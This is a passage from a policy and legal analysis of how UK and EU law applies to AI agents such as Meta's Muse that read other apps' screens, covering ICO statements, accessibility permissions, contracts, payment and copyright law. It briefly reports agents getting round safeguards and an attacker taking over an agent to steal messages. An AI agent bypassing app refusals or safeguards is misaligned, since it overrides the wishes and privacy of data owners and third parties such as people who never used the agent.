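The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, had given a general warning on 8 October. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had also contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

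In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said the regulator had explained Meta's duties to the company before the launch. Those duties include making sure that "users and the wider public" can understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The wider public includes people in Maya's position, who may never have opened Muse, so a settings menu inside the app would not be enough for them.

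Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. The scheme may reveal problems sooner than a formal investigation would. But the statement does not specify what Meta will report or how often, and the ICO would need its ordinary legal powers to force a change.

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* that two other regulators published statements on the same day. The Competition and Markets Authority's statement covered consumer law, and the Financial Conduct Authority's covered agents that handle money.

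The ICO is still working on detailed guidance. It asked for evidence on agents by 20 November, with questions about security, logging and who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Who counts as the controller matters a great deal for screenshots. Heaton, a consultant who advises businesses, tells them that responsibility for an agent they use lies mostly with them, not its developer. That may be right for a company that uses an agent on its customers' records, but it does not apply to Tom, whom the household exemption probably covers.

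Whittaker, Signal's president, says app developers need tools against outside agents, including Muse. Such agents often use an accessibility permission to read other apps. This permission is hard to reconcile with data minimization because it covers nearly every app on the phone and remains active after the task ends.

How far this concern applies to Muse depends on how someone uses it. A person who only writes to Muse in WhatsApp has not given it access to the rest of the phone. The ICO's statement does not mention accessibility permissions. For any agent that relies on these permissions, the access Google must open by August 2027 could be an improvement if it comes with a clearer request for consent and ends when the task does. It could also give the agent a second way to read the same screen.

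### Does an app's refusal have legal force?

For stored data and structured tasks, the Commission's decision covers only what the app has chosen to share, so it gives an assistant no right to demand Signal's message database. For on-screen content, a developer who wants to enforce a refusal must rely on other laws.

An app's owner can use its contract with users to restrict what agents read. In a 2015 case about a site that copied Ryanair's flight data, the Court of Justice held that a company may use contract terms to restrict the use of a database that copyright and database rights do not protect. A bank can therefore forbid customers to let agents read its app, and may close the account of a customer who does. But the contract binds the agent's provider only if the provider has also accepted it. A court could also refuse to apply a term that is unfair to consumers, and whether a ban on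 all AI assistance would be unfair is debatable.

Other laws limit the access a bank can refuse. Since June 2025, EU accessibility law has required most consumer banking services to work for disabled people, so a bank could not lawfully block screen readers to stop agents. Payment law also gives customers the right to let a registered company read their account information. That company has to identify itself to the bank and may use the data only for the service the customer asked for. An AI agent that reads balances from the screen does not automatically identify itself or limit its use of the data in this way, and its provider may need to register if it offers this as a service.

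Anti-circumvention law is most useful to film companies. EU copyright law forbids getting around effective technical measures that stop unauthorised copying of protected works, which plainly covers breaking the encryption on a streamed film. It is doubtful whether the law also covers a flag that hides a chat from screenshots. A long message may qualify for copyright, but an account balance or a six-digit login code does not. Signal also sets its flag to keep chats private, not to protect its users' copyright, and Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about whether the Windows flag is a form of DRM.

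Computer-crime law covers people who break into a system without the right to do so, such as an attacker who takes over an agent to steal messages. It applies much less clearly to Tom, who owns the phone and has allowed the agent to read it.

An app's refusal could also matter indirectly, through the GDPR. If an app has clearly signalled that assistants should not read its chats, an assistant provider that ignores the signal will find it harder to claim that people like Maya should have expected their chats to be read. No settled rule gives the signal this effect, and ByteDance's protocol for letting apps refuse Doubao has no legal status in Europe. The argument rests on Maya's rights over her own data, not on Signal's wishes as a company. A shop that blocks agents to stop customers from comparing prices could not use this argument, because prices are not personal data.
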